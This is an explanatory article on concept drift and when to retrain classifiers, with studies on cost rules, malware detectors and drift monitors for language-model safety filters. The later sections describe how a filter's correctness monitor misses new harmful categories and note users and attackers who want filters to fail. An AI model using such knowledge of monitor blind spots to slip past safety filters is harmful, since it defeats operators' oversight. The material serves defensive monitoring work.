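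The comparison also favours the forests in two ways. First, a forest is usually a stronger classifier than a single tree or naive Bayes, with or without drift, and the paper concludes that the choice of classifier often matters more than drift detection. Second, the comparison leaves out the cost of retraining. On the electricity data, the forests retrained after every 50 examples, or about 900 times, which would cost about 27 million dollars at 30,000 dollars per retraining.

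*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) reports 3,933 simulated runs with a linear classifier, allowing at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per stream and including a delay before each new model took effect. The table shows accuracy after a concept drift halfway through artificial streams, for a classifier that stayed fixed between retrainings.

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
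| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Retrain when recent error passes a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain at ADWIN alarms | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule clearly outperformed both triggers under abrupt and gradual drift. The error threshold used 66% to 77% of its allowed retrainings before the drift happened, mostly in response to noise. ADWIN retrained too rarely, using only 30% of its allowed retrainings under gradual drift. Under recurring drift, both triggers did better than the schedule, but the error threshold's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

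These conditions favor a schedule. Every stream contained a drift, so some of the scheduled retrainings always had a drift to correct. The comparison also ignored the money a real team would have saved on the retrainings ADWIN left unused. The result shows that these triggers can make poor use of a fixed retraining budget, but it does not show that a schedule costs less.

A schedule also fails if the interval is too short for the approval process. In one simulated setting, a new model was due every 500 steps, but training and deployment took 520. The simulator allowed only one retraining at a time, so it skipped every second scheduled retraining.

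Some of Dasari's other findings support ignoring alarms about input drift. In a set of 590,000 card transactions, 190 of 428 features had shifted significantly, but the classifier showed no consistent loss of performance. When the classifier learned from every example as it arrived, none of 54 comparisons showed a practically important difference between retraining policies, including never retraining. Learning this way requires a label for every example soon after it arrives, which a fraud team does not have.

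Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, report the opposite of Dasari's main result. Their program learned from past results when to update a model that predicts flight delays. It updated the model in 1.6% of time windows, compared with 9.9% for a fixed schedule, and used 88% less computing time for updates. It also had a higher F1 score (0.21 compared with 0.17), which combines the share of delay warnings that were right with the share of delays found. But a rule that called every flight late would have scored about 0.30, so these results are poor evidence about when to retrain a useful classifier.

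Where a schedule does make sense, the break-even rule can help to set its interval. Suppose the extra error of an ageing model grows steadily by g with each decision. If the team retrains every n decisions, the average extra cost per decision is e · g · n / 2 for the errors and c / n for retraining. The sum is lowest at

n = √[2c / (e · g)]

If the error rises by 1 point per million decisions, the best retraining interval at the prices above is about 1.7 million decisions. This assumes that the error grows steadily, so a team that retrains on a schedule still needs occasional audits to catch sudden drift.

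### Rules that take the cost into account

Žliobaitė and colleagues treat each update as an investment and divide the gain in accuracy by the cost. To measure the gain, they keep the old model running beside the new one until the next update. They tested this on eight months of hourly data from a chemical reactor. Updating after every measurement gave the lowest error, but updating after every 54 measurements gave the largest gain relative to cost. They counted only computing costs and assumed labels were free.

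When a team can choose only one fix, it should compare savings minus cost rather than savings divided by cost. A new threshold that costs 2,000 dollars and saves 20,000 returns ten times its cost. Retraining that costs 30,000 dollars and saves 114,000 returns less than four times its cost, yet it leaves the team 66,000 dollars better off than the new threshold would.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis estimate the benefit of retraining from recent labelled data and the unlabelled inputs that the classifier now has to answer. Their program, CARA, adds up the old model's mistakes on the labelled data and gives more weight to those that resemble the current inputs. For one input q and a labelled dataset D, the estimate is

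mistakes near q = average over D of similarity(q, x) · [1 if the model is wrong on x, otherwise 0]

CARA calculates this for the recent data and for the model's training data, then subtracts the second result from the first. If the current inputs move towards the boundary while the labelled data stay the same, the two results are nearly equal and CARA keeps the model. The difference is also small if house prices have changed only for studio flats and all the current requests concern mansions. In Case 2, however, the recent labelled data also cluster around 0 and contain more mistakes there than the old data did, so the difference is positive and CARA might retrain for no gain.

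On the electricity data, one version of CARA retrained 2.4 times on average, compared with 20 times for ADWIN. Its accuracy was 68%, compared with 72% for ADWIN and 64% for a model that was never retrained. Whether retraining less often is worth losing 4 points of accuracy depends on how much harm an error does. By the researchers' measure of total cost, CARA came much closer than ADWIN to the best possible schedule, but that measure favors CARA because it uses CARA's own estimate of the harm from an old model.

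Regol and colleagues instead forecast how accurate the current model and its possible replacements will be. They fit a simple regression to the record of past models, using each model's age and the amount of drift since it was trained. Their method then compares pessimistic estimates of the total cost with and without retraining. The method had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA was slightly better on the seventh.

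A drift detector alone is a poor trigger because it ignores the cost of retraining. On the electricity data, ADWIN retrained once on average at every cost. The best schedule in hindsight never retrained when retraining cost as much as getting 90% of a period's predictions wrong, but retrained 5.6 times when it cost as much as getting 10% wrong. The forecasting method adjusted to the cost, averaging 0.1 retrainings at the higher cost and 2.5 at the lower one. But it needs several past models and their results, so a team facing its first alarm cannot use it.

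### Whether there is enough new data

Even when retraining is worthwhile, a team that retrains right after a sudden drift may have too few new examples, but if it waits too long, the old model keeps making avoidable mistakes. *When to Retrain After Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) proposes a test called CALIPER that checks, without training the main model, whether there is enough data to retrain.

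CALIPER is for time series, where the task is to predict the next values. After an alarm, it makes simple predictions from earlier moments in the new data that resemble the present one. It repeats them with more and more weight on the closest matches. If the system follows a stable pattern, closer matches should give better predictions. CALIPER recommends retraining once the total error never rises as the weighting becomes stricter, provided that there are enough close matches. It measures their number as

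effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Ten equal weights count as ten examples, while one large weight among many tiny ones counts as little more than one.

The researchers compared CALIPER with fixed samples of 128, 512 and 2,048 observations on four datasets. The best fixed size varied. For one type of neural network, 512 was best on data from a simulated chemical plant and worst on recordings of human movement. CALIPER usually came close to the best fixed size without being given that size in advance.

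The test needs no separate labels because the next value in the series serves as the label. A fraud filter does need them, because its inputs do not reveal which payments were fraudulent. A team with a classifier can train one model on half of its new labels and another on all of them. If the second is clearly better on later data, more labels would probably help further. None of these checks shows whether retraining is worth its cost, so they supplement the break-even rule.

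### One alarm from start to finish

The following case uses made-up numbers. A bank's classifier sorts customer messages into those about cards and all others. Each misrouted message costs 2 dollars of staff time, and the bank expects 1,000,000 messages before the next planned update. Retraining costs 30,000 dollars, including a full set of new labels, validation and approval, so it breaks even if it lowers the error rate by 1.5 percentage points. The classifier's error rate was 6% at deployment. KS tests now raise an alarm for 6 of its 40 features.

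The team first looks for a fault in the data. One of the six features, the age of the customer's account, has been zero for every message from the bank's mobile app since a software release on Thursday. The team repairs the feed, restores the correct values and repeats the tests. The other five features still differ from the reference window.

Next, the team checks whether these five shifts have a common cause. The app's share of messages has risen from 30% to 55%, and the rest come by email. App messages are shorter, which explains most of the change in message length and in three word counts. Within each channel, the features have changed only slightly. This suggests the audit should look at the two channels separately.

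For the audit, clerks label a random sample of 1,000 messages that arrived after the change, and the team runs the repaired classifier on them. It misclassifies 9.5% of them, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The error rate is still 6% for emails but has doubled to about 12% for app messages. Over 1,000,000 messages, the overall rise of 3.5 points would cost 70,000 dollars. Retraining could therefore be worth its cost, but only if it recovers enough of that loss.

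Many of the misclassified app messages concern the bank's new virtual card. Messages about cards have become more common in the app, so the classifier's threshold for them is now too high. The team uses the audit sample to choose a new threshold for app messages. It also trains a candidate model on the old data and 2,000 newly labelled messages, since the old labels are still correct. It then compares all the options on 2,000 later messages.

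| Option | Error | Savings (dollars) | Cost (dollars) | Savings minus cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 9.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New threshold for app messages | 8.1% | 28,000 | 2,000 | 26,000 |
| Retrain | 7.0% | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |

Retraining passes the break-even test when compared with doing nothing, because it lowers the error by 2.5 points. But the new threshold, which the team puts into use the same day, achieves more than half of this improvement. Retraining would now have to lower the error by another 1.5 points to pay for itself, and the candidate lowers it by only 1.1, worth 22,000 dollars.

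This estimate has a margin of error of 1.1 points, so the true difference could be above 1.5. To narrow the margin, the team runs both models on 20,000 further messages. The models disagree on 1,200, and clerks label only those, at a dollar each. The candidate is right on 700 of them, and the old model with its new threshold is right on 500. The difference is 1.0 point, with a margin of 0.3, so even the upper end is below 1.5. Over 1,000,000 messages, the candidate would correct 35,000 mistakes and make 25,000 new ones.

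The team keeps the old model with its new threshold. If the bank expected 2,000,000 messages before the next update, retraining would break even at 0.75 points, and the same results would favour it. The team stores the new labels for the planned update and replaces the reference window. It also schedules another audit of app messages in a month, because customers may ask different questions once they are used to the virtual card.

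## Where an adversary causes the drift: malware detectors and safety filters

People who write malware (malicious software) gain when a detector lets their programs through, unlike the bank customers in the last example, who gained nothing when their messages were misrouted. Some chatbot users likewise want its safety filter to fail. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, note that attackers modify malware both to change what it does and to avoid detection. Drift can therefore be deliberate, and a team has to allow for this when judging an alarm.

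### Why a small shift deserves more attention

In the example with two normally distributed classes, let the upper class be malware, centred at 2, and the lower class harmless software, centred at −2. The detector's boundary is at 0. Now suppose a within-class shift moves malware towards the boundary while harmless software stays where it was.

| Centre of the malware class | Malware that the detector misses |
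|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 31% |

The first step adds 4 percentage points to the share of missed malware, the second adds 9 and the third adds 15. In data from a shop or a hospital, a shift like the first might be a temporary fluctuation. An adversary who benefits from the shift has a reason to continue in the same direction, so a shift that would be harmless elsewhere may be an early sign of evasion.

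Malware, like fraud, is usually rare, so such a shift may barely change overall figures. If 1% of files are malware and the malware class moves from 2 to 1, the detector misses seven times as much malware, but its overall error rate rises only from 2.3% to 2.4%. The KS distance between the old and new files is only 0.004, so a KS test would need windows of about 250,000 files to detect the shift.

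An adversary affects both sides of the break-even rule. Errors cost more, which favours retraining, because one missed malicious program can disable a company's machines. But a new model may become outdated sooner. If attackers adapt after 250,000 decisions instead of 1,000,000, the improvement needed to break even at the earlier prices rises from 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

Ignoring alarms also becomes riskier, because more of them are likely to signal harmful shifts. This is a good reason to check every alarm quickly, but not to retrain without checking.

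### New variants and new families

A malware detector separates malicious programs from harmless ones. Other classifiers sort malicious programs into families of related programs. *DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes changes within a known class, such as a new variant of a family, from changes among families, such as the arrival of a new family.

A new malware family affects a malware detector and a family classifier differently. For the detector, it is a within-class shift, because the new programs are still malware. The family classifier has no correct answer for them until the team adds a category, so retraining it on the old categories cannot help. He and colleagues add the category by replacing the last layer of a neural network and keeping what the earlier layers have learned. When a new variant of a known family appears, the categories stay the same and the old labels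 are still correct, so the team can add new examples to the old ones.

In 2024, drift detectors were not very good at finding the within-class changes that caused errors. A study by He and colleagues tested five of them on a neural network that detects Android malware, using 4,410 malicious and 43,641 harmless apps from 2015 to 2020. Each detector gave every app a drift score, and the researchers used AUC to measure how well the scores separated misclassified apps from correctly classified ones.

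| Detector | What raises the drift score | Average AUC, 2016–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain uncertainty | Low confidence of the classifier | 0.647 |
| Transcendent | Low confidence compared with similar training apps | 0.660 |
| CADE | Distance from the centre of every known class | 0.645 |
| HCC | Uncertainty and distance from the nearest training apps | 0.667 |
| DREAM | Uncertainty and unstable predictions | 0.791 |

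DREAM tests whether a prediction is stable by compressing an app into a short description, rebuilding the app from it, and comparing the classifier's predictions for the original and rebuilt versions. Even with DREAM, a misclassified app had about a 21% chance of scoring lower than a correctly classified one.

CADE's AUC fell from 0.721 in 2016 to 0.487 in 2020, slightly worse than guessing. CADE measures how unusual an app is without using the classifier, and He and colleagues conclude that a drift detector should use the classifier too. The results for older detectors barely support this, because CADE's average AUC was almost the same as that of the classifier's uncertainty alone. DREAM's higher AUC is better evidence, although DREAM also differs from CADE in other ways.

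DREAM also did better on new families. When the researchers withheld one family at a time from training, its AUC averaged 8% to 16% higher than those of plain uncertainty, Transcendent and CADE. It also needed fewer labels to adapt, because analysts recorded each app's behaviour, such as stealing data, as well as its family. In one test, it reached 90.5% accuracy with 20 labelled apps, while ordinary retraining needed 100 to reach 90.1%.

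### Retraining malware classifiers only after an alarm

Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, compared never retraining with retraining on every new batch and retraining only after an alarm. They used five families of Android malware dated from 2008 to 2020. Each classifier had to distinguish one family from another. Programs from the first family arrived in date order, in batches of 50.

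Their detector sorts the programs from two neighbouring batches into clusters and measures how distinct the clusters are. For each program, let a be its average distance from the other programs in its cluster, and b its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette coefficient is

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The coefficient is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart. The detector raises an alarm if the average coefficient changes by more than 0.05 from one pair of batches to the next. The table shows the number of models trained under each policy.

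| Family | Retraining on every batch | Retraining after alarms | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airpush | 154 | 96 | 38% |
| SMSreg | 84 | 50 | 40% |
| Malap | 70 | 48 | 31% |
| Boxer | 69 | 35 | 49% |
| Agent | 46 | 27 | 41% |
| Total | 423 | 256 | 39% |

On average, accuracy was less than 1% lower with retraining only after alarms than with retraining on every batch. Some of the retraining that alarms triggered was probably unnecessary too. The Boxer malware family caused 34 alarms, although it was one of the three families for which a fixed model lost the least accuracy. For SMSreg, the fixed model's accuracy sometimes recovered without retraining. Mishra and Stamp suggest that old variants had come back into use, which is a reason to keep old models.

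In August 2026, Berruz Chungata and colleagues repeated the comparison with all 20 ordered pairs of the same five families. They tested the clustering method, MMD (the test that compares whole inputs), and a one-class support vector machine (SVM). The one-class SVM draws a boundary around most of a reference batch, and the detector raises an alarm if the ratio of programs outside the boundary to those inside changes too much. The table shows the results for a small neural network, with each detector set to balance accuracy against the number of retrainings.

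| Policy | Accuracy | Reduction in retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 82.5% | 100% |
| Retrain on every batch | 96.7% | None |
| Retrain after one-class SVM alarms | 94.9% | 65% |
| Retrain after clustering alarms | 94.8% | 58% |
| Retrain after MMD alarms | 93.8% | 69% |

With the one-class SVM, the team would get 87% of the benefit of constant retraining with about a third of the retrainings, compared with 80% for MMD with slightly fewer. The one-class SVM also took the least computing time, because the program refits it only after an alarm. Berruz Chungata and colleagues suggest that it may respond mainly to changes that affect the classifier, while MMD responds to more kinds of change. They did not test this explanation, and MMD caused no more retrainings than the one-class SVM.

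Each of the three detectors received programs from only one family, so it measured within-class shift directly. The examples from the other family never changed. This is why the detectors' success does not contradict the earlier examples of needless and missing alarms, even though all three compare only inputs. To form single-family batches in practice, a team must already know which family each program belongs to, and a program that has fooled the classifier may end up in the wrong batch. The results therefore do not show how well these detectors would work on a mixed stream of unlabelled files.

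The 2026 experiment also exaggerates the benefit of retraining. The researchers chose each model's settings by its accuracy on the same examples they later tested it on, and they describe the results as an upper bound. Choosing settings this way helped constant retraining most, because it had a model tuned to every test batch, while the fixed model was tuned only to the first. The task in both studies also differed from a malware detector's, because every program was malicious.

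Neither study tried a slower schedule. Retraining on every third batch would save about as many retrainings as the one-class SVM did, and might be just as accurate. In Dasari's simulations, a fixed schedule did better than alarms under abrupt and gradual drift. The malware studies show that retraining on every batch was unnecessary, but not that the alarms came at the right times.

### Features that stop separating the classes

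Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, studied malware detectors using 1.5 million Windows files in monthly batches and a large collection of Android apps in quarterly batches. To explain why the detectors got worse, they measured whether the features that separated malware from harmless software in the training data still did so in the next batch.

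A feature points to malware if its values are significantly higher in malware than in harmless software, and to harmless software if the reverse is true. Some features point to neither class. A feature is stable if it points to the same class in the training data and the new batch. It has changed if it points to the opposite class, or if it points to a class in only one of the two datasets. The stability score is

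stability = (number of stable features − number of changed features) / number of all features

If 60 of 100 features are stable, 15 have changed and 25 point to neither class in both datasets, the score is 0.45.

Higher stability scores went with higher F1 scores, with a correlation of 0.58 on Android and 0.72 on Windows. Stability therefore accounted for about a third of the variation in F1 on Android and half on Windows, and batches with similar stability could still have quite different F1 scores. The correlation also combines results from several retraining policies, so it partly reflects differences between the policies. A team could use the stability score to find which features have lost their value, but not to decide whether to retrain. The score also requires labels for the new batch, and with those labels the team could measure the detector's errors directly.

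The same study compared ways of retraining. The table gives the average F1 scores of a random forest when 1% of harmless programs cause a false alarm.

| Policy | Windows | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 66.3 | 78.1 |
| Retrain with labels for all new files | 91.4 | 86.1 |
| Retrain with labels for a selected 10% | 90.3 | 84.4 |
| Retrain on the detector's own most confident answers for 10% | 60.3 | 78.0 |

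Retraining clearly helped on both platforms, although part of the drift in the Windows data is artificial because the researchers joined two releases of a dataset whose creators had sampled files differently. In the third row, a program called BADGE selected files that were varied and hard for the detector to classify. This reduced the number of labels needed by 90% but lowered F1 by 1 to 2 points. These files cannot also serve as an audit sample, because the detector makes more mistakes on them than on typical files.

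The last row shows the risk of retraining automatically without new labels. The detector's mistakes became training data for the next version, and on Windows this was worse than doing nothing. When the program used the detector's answers for 80% of the new files, the score fell further, to 56.1 on Windows and 75.0 on Android. Adding a few of the detector's answers did help after analysts had labelled 1% or 2% of the files and the team had retrained the detector on those files.

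Retraining on fresh data also gives attackers a chance to poison that data, as He and colleagues mention. The decision to retrain should therefore account for the work of checking the new data and labels.

### A monitor that follows a safety filter's correctness

A safety filter is a classifier that labels the traffic of a language-model application as safe or unsafe. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) added to such filters a small layer that estimates whether each verdict is correct. Their drift monitor tracks these estimates instead of comparing new inputs with older ones.

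In the drift experiments, the filter was Llama-Guard-3, a language model trained to judge a user's prompt together with the chatbot's response. For each pair, the added layer reads 4,096 numbers from the filter's internal state. The layer contains two logistic regressions, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" verdicts, and each estimates the probability that the verdict agrees with the operator's written policy. A wrong "safe" verdict means the filter missed a violation, and a wrong "unsafe" verdict means it blocked something harmless.

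The researchers trained the regressions on labels from another language model that applied the policy. These labels agreed with human ones 92% to 93% of the time. If the estimated probability that a verdict is correct falls below 50%, the system reverses the verdict. These reversals raised the filter's agreement with the policy from 92.3% to 94.3% on the type of traffic used in the drift experiments.

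For each type of verdict, the monitor counts the cases with an estimated probability below 50% and, separately, those below 95%. It keeps a running total for each count, which grows when such cases become more frequent than in the reference traffic and shrinks when they do not. It raises an alarm when any total passes its threshold. The monitor should therefore not raise an alarm if users start to discuss a new topic but the estimates stay high.

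The estimates still depend only on the inputs, so the monitor, like other methods without current labels, cannot detect when the correct label for an input changes, such as when the operator prohibits something it used to allow. The estimates can also become inaccurate when the traffic changes.

To simulate drift, Sandoval and Topcu left ten categories of harmful content out of the added layer's training data. They then mixed one category at a time into ordinary traffic, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The table compares their monitor with a distribution-only detector, a KS test on the filter's scores.

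| Monitor | Runs with an alarm | Median share of new content at the alarm | False alarms on streams without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated correctness | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| KS test on scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |

The correctness monitor raised its alarm about 1,200 items earlier but had more false alarms. A stricter threshold would probably have narrowed both differences, so the comparison does not show that monitoring correctness is a better way to detect harmful drift. The researchers also did not test a change of topic that left the filter's accuracy intact, which would have shown whether the monitor avoids needless alarms.

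### Repairing the added layer instead of the filter

After an alarm, the system obtains 300 new labels and refits the two regressions. It then tests the update on another 300 labelled items. It accepts the update if, compared with the levels before the drift, the share of unsafe content it catches is no more than 5 percentage points lower and the share of safe content it blocks is no more than 5 points higher. If the update fails, the system can obtain more labels, up to a total of 1,500.

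In 79 of 100 simulated episodes, an update passed within this budget, so the filter itself needed no retraining. In 64 of those 79, the first attempt passed. The median number of labels used across all 100 episodes was 600. When the researchers removed the budget and used all the available labels, an update passed in 87 episodes.

Calling all 79 episodes repairs is generous, because the share of unsafe content caught rose in only 44 of them. It stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, and the median change was 1.4 points. In the episodes that passed, the system was already catching a median of 79% of unsafe content before the update. The paper gives the required minimum for only one episode, where it was 76%. If the other minimums were similar, many of these systems still met their standard when the alarm came and didn't need the update.

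Sandoval and Topcu retrained the filter itself in only one episode, after every update of the added layer had failed. Those failures don't show that retraining was necessary, because the small test sets had made an adequate system look inadequate. On a larger set of 2,820 items, the old filter with refitted regressions met the standard and caught 78.4% of unsafe content. The retrained filter with refitted regressions caught 79.2%, and both blocked the same share of safe content.

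The monitor can also miss new categories when drift repeats. In five further simulations, a new category arrived after each successful update, and the monitor added the previous categories to its reference traffic. Two of the five ended when a new category caused no alarm, because the reference traffic already contained so much harmful content that the new arrivals hardly changed the counts. Without an alarm the system obtained no labels, so nobody could tell whether the new content was doing harm. An operator who updates the reference after every alarm should therefore also label a random sample from time to time.

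All of this drift came from a fixed schedule. No adversary observed the filter and responded to it, so the 79% success rate may not hold against real attackers.

### When the embeddings change and confidence stays high

Some safety classifiers take embeddings as input, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text. If the team updates the language model, the same text may get a different embedding, and the classifier's old boundary may no longer separate safe texts from unsafe ones accurately.

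Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tested how much change a toxicity classifier can tolerate. They trained a logistic regression on embeddings of online comments, half of them toxic, then added random noise to the embeddings. At a noise level of 0.02, the AUC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and the classifier made more than 70% of its mistakes with a confidence above 80%.

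These results show the risk of estimating accuracy from confidence. An average confidence of 73% implies an error rate of 27%, but the actual rate was 48%. A drift alarm would have been more useful, because even a simple test of the scores would detect a 12-point fall in average confidence. With two windows of 1,000 comments, a fall that large is more than ten times its standard error.

The noise also rotated the embeddings by about 31 degrees, not the roughly 1 degree that Sahoo and colleagues describe. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, so its total length was about 0.02 · √896, or 0.6, compared with 1 for the original embedding. Noise up to half as large, which rotates the embeddings by up to about 17 degrees, reduced the AUC by less than 5%.

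The paper reports that the AUC also collapsed when the researchers moved every embedding by the same small amount in the same direction. This is hard to explain, because for a linear classifier such a move adds nearly the same amount to every score and should hardly change their order or the AUC. Other researchers would need to repeat the test before anyone relied on the result. The paper also concludes that training a model to follow instructions makes its embeddings harder to classify, but the instruction-trained model was much larger than the other one, which could explain the difference.

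The experiment used artificial noise instead of a real model update or an adversary, and the paper lists the size of the changes in real updates as unknown. The risk is still plausible, and it also applies to Sandoval and Topcu's added layer, because that layer depends on the filter's internal state. They kept the filter fixed while monitoring it and refitted the regressions after retraining it.

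Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the safety classifier with every language model update. A team could first run a labelled sample through the new model and measure the classifier's errors, which takes less work than retraining. The team knows the update date in advance, so it can do this before the new model goes into use.
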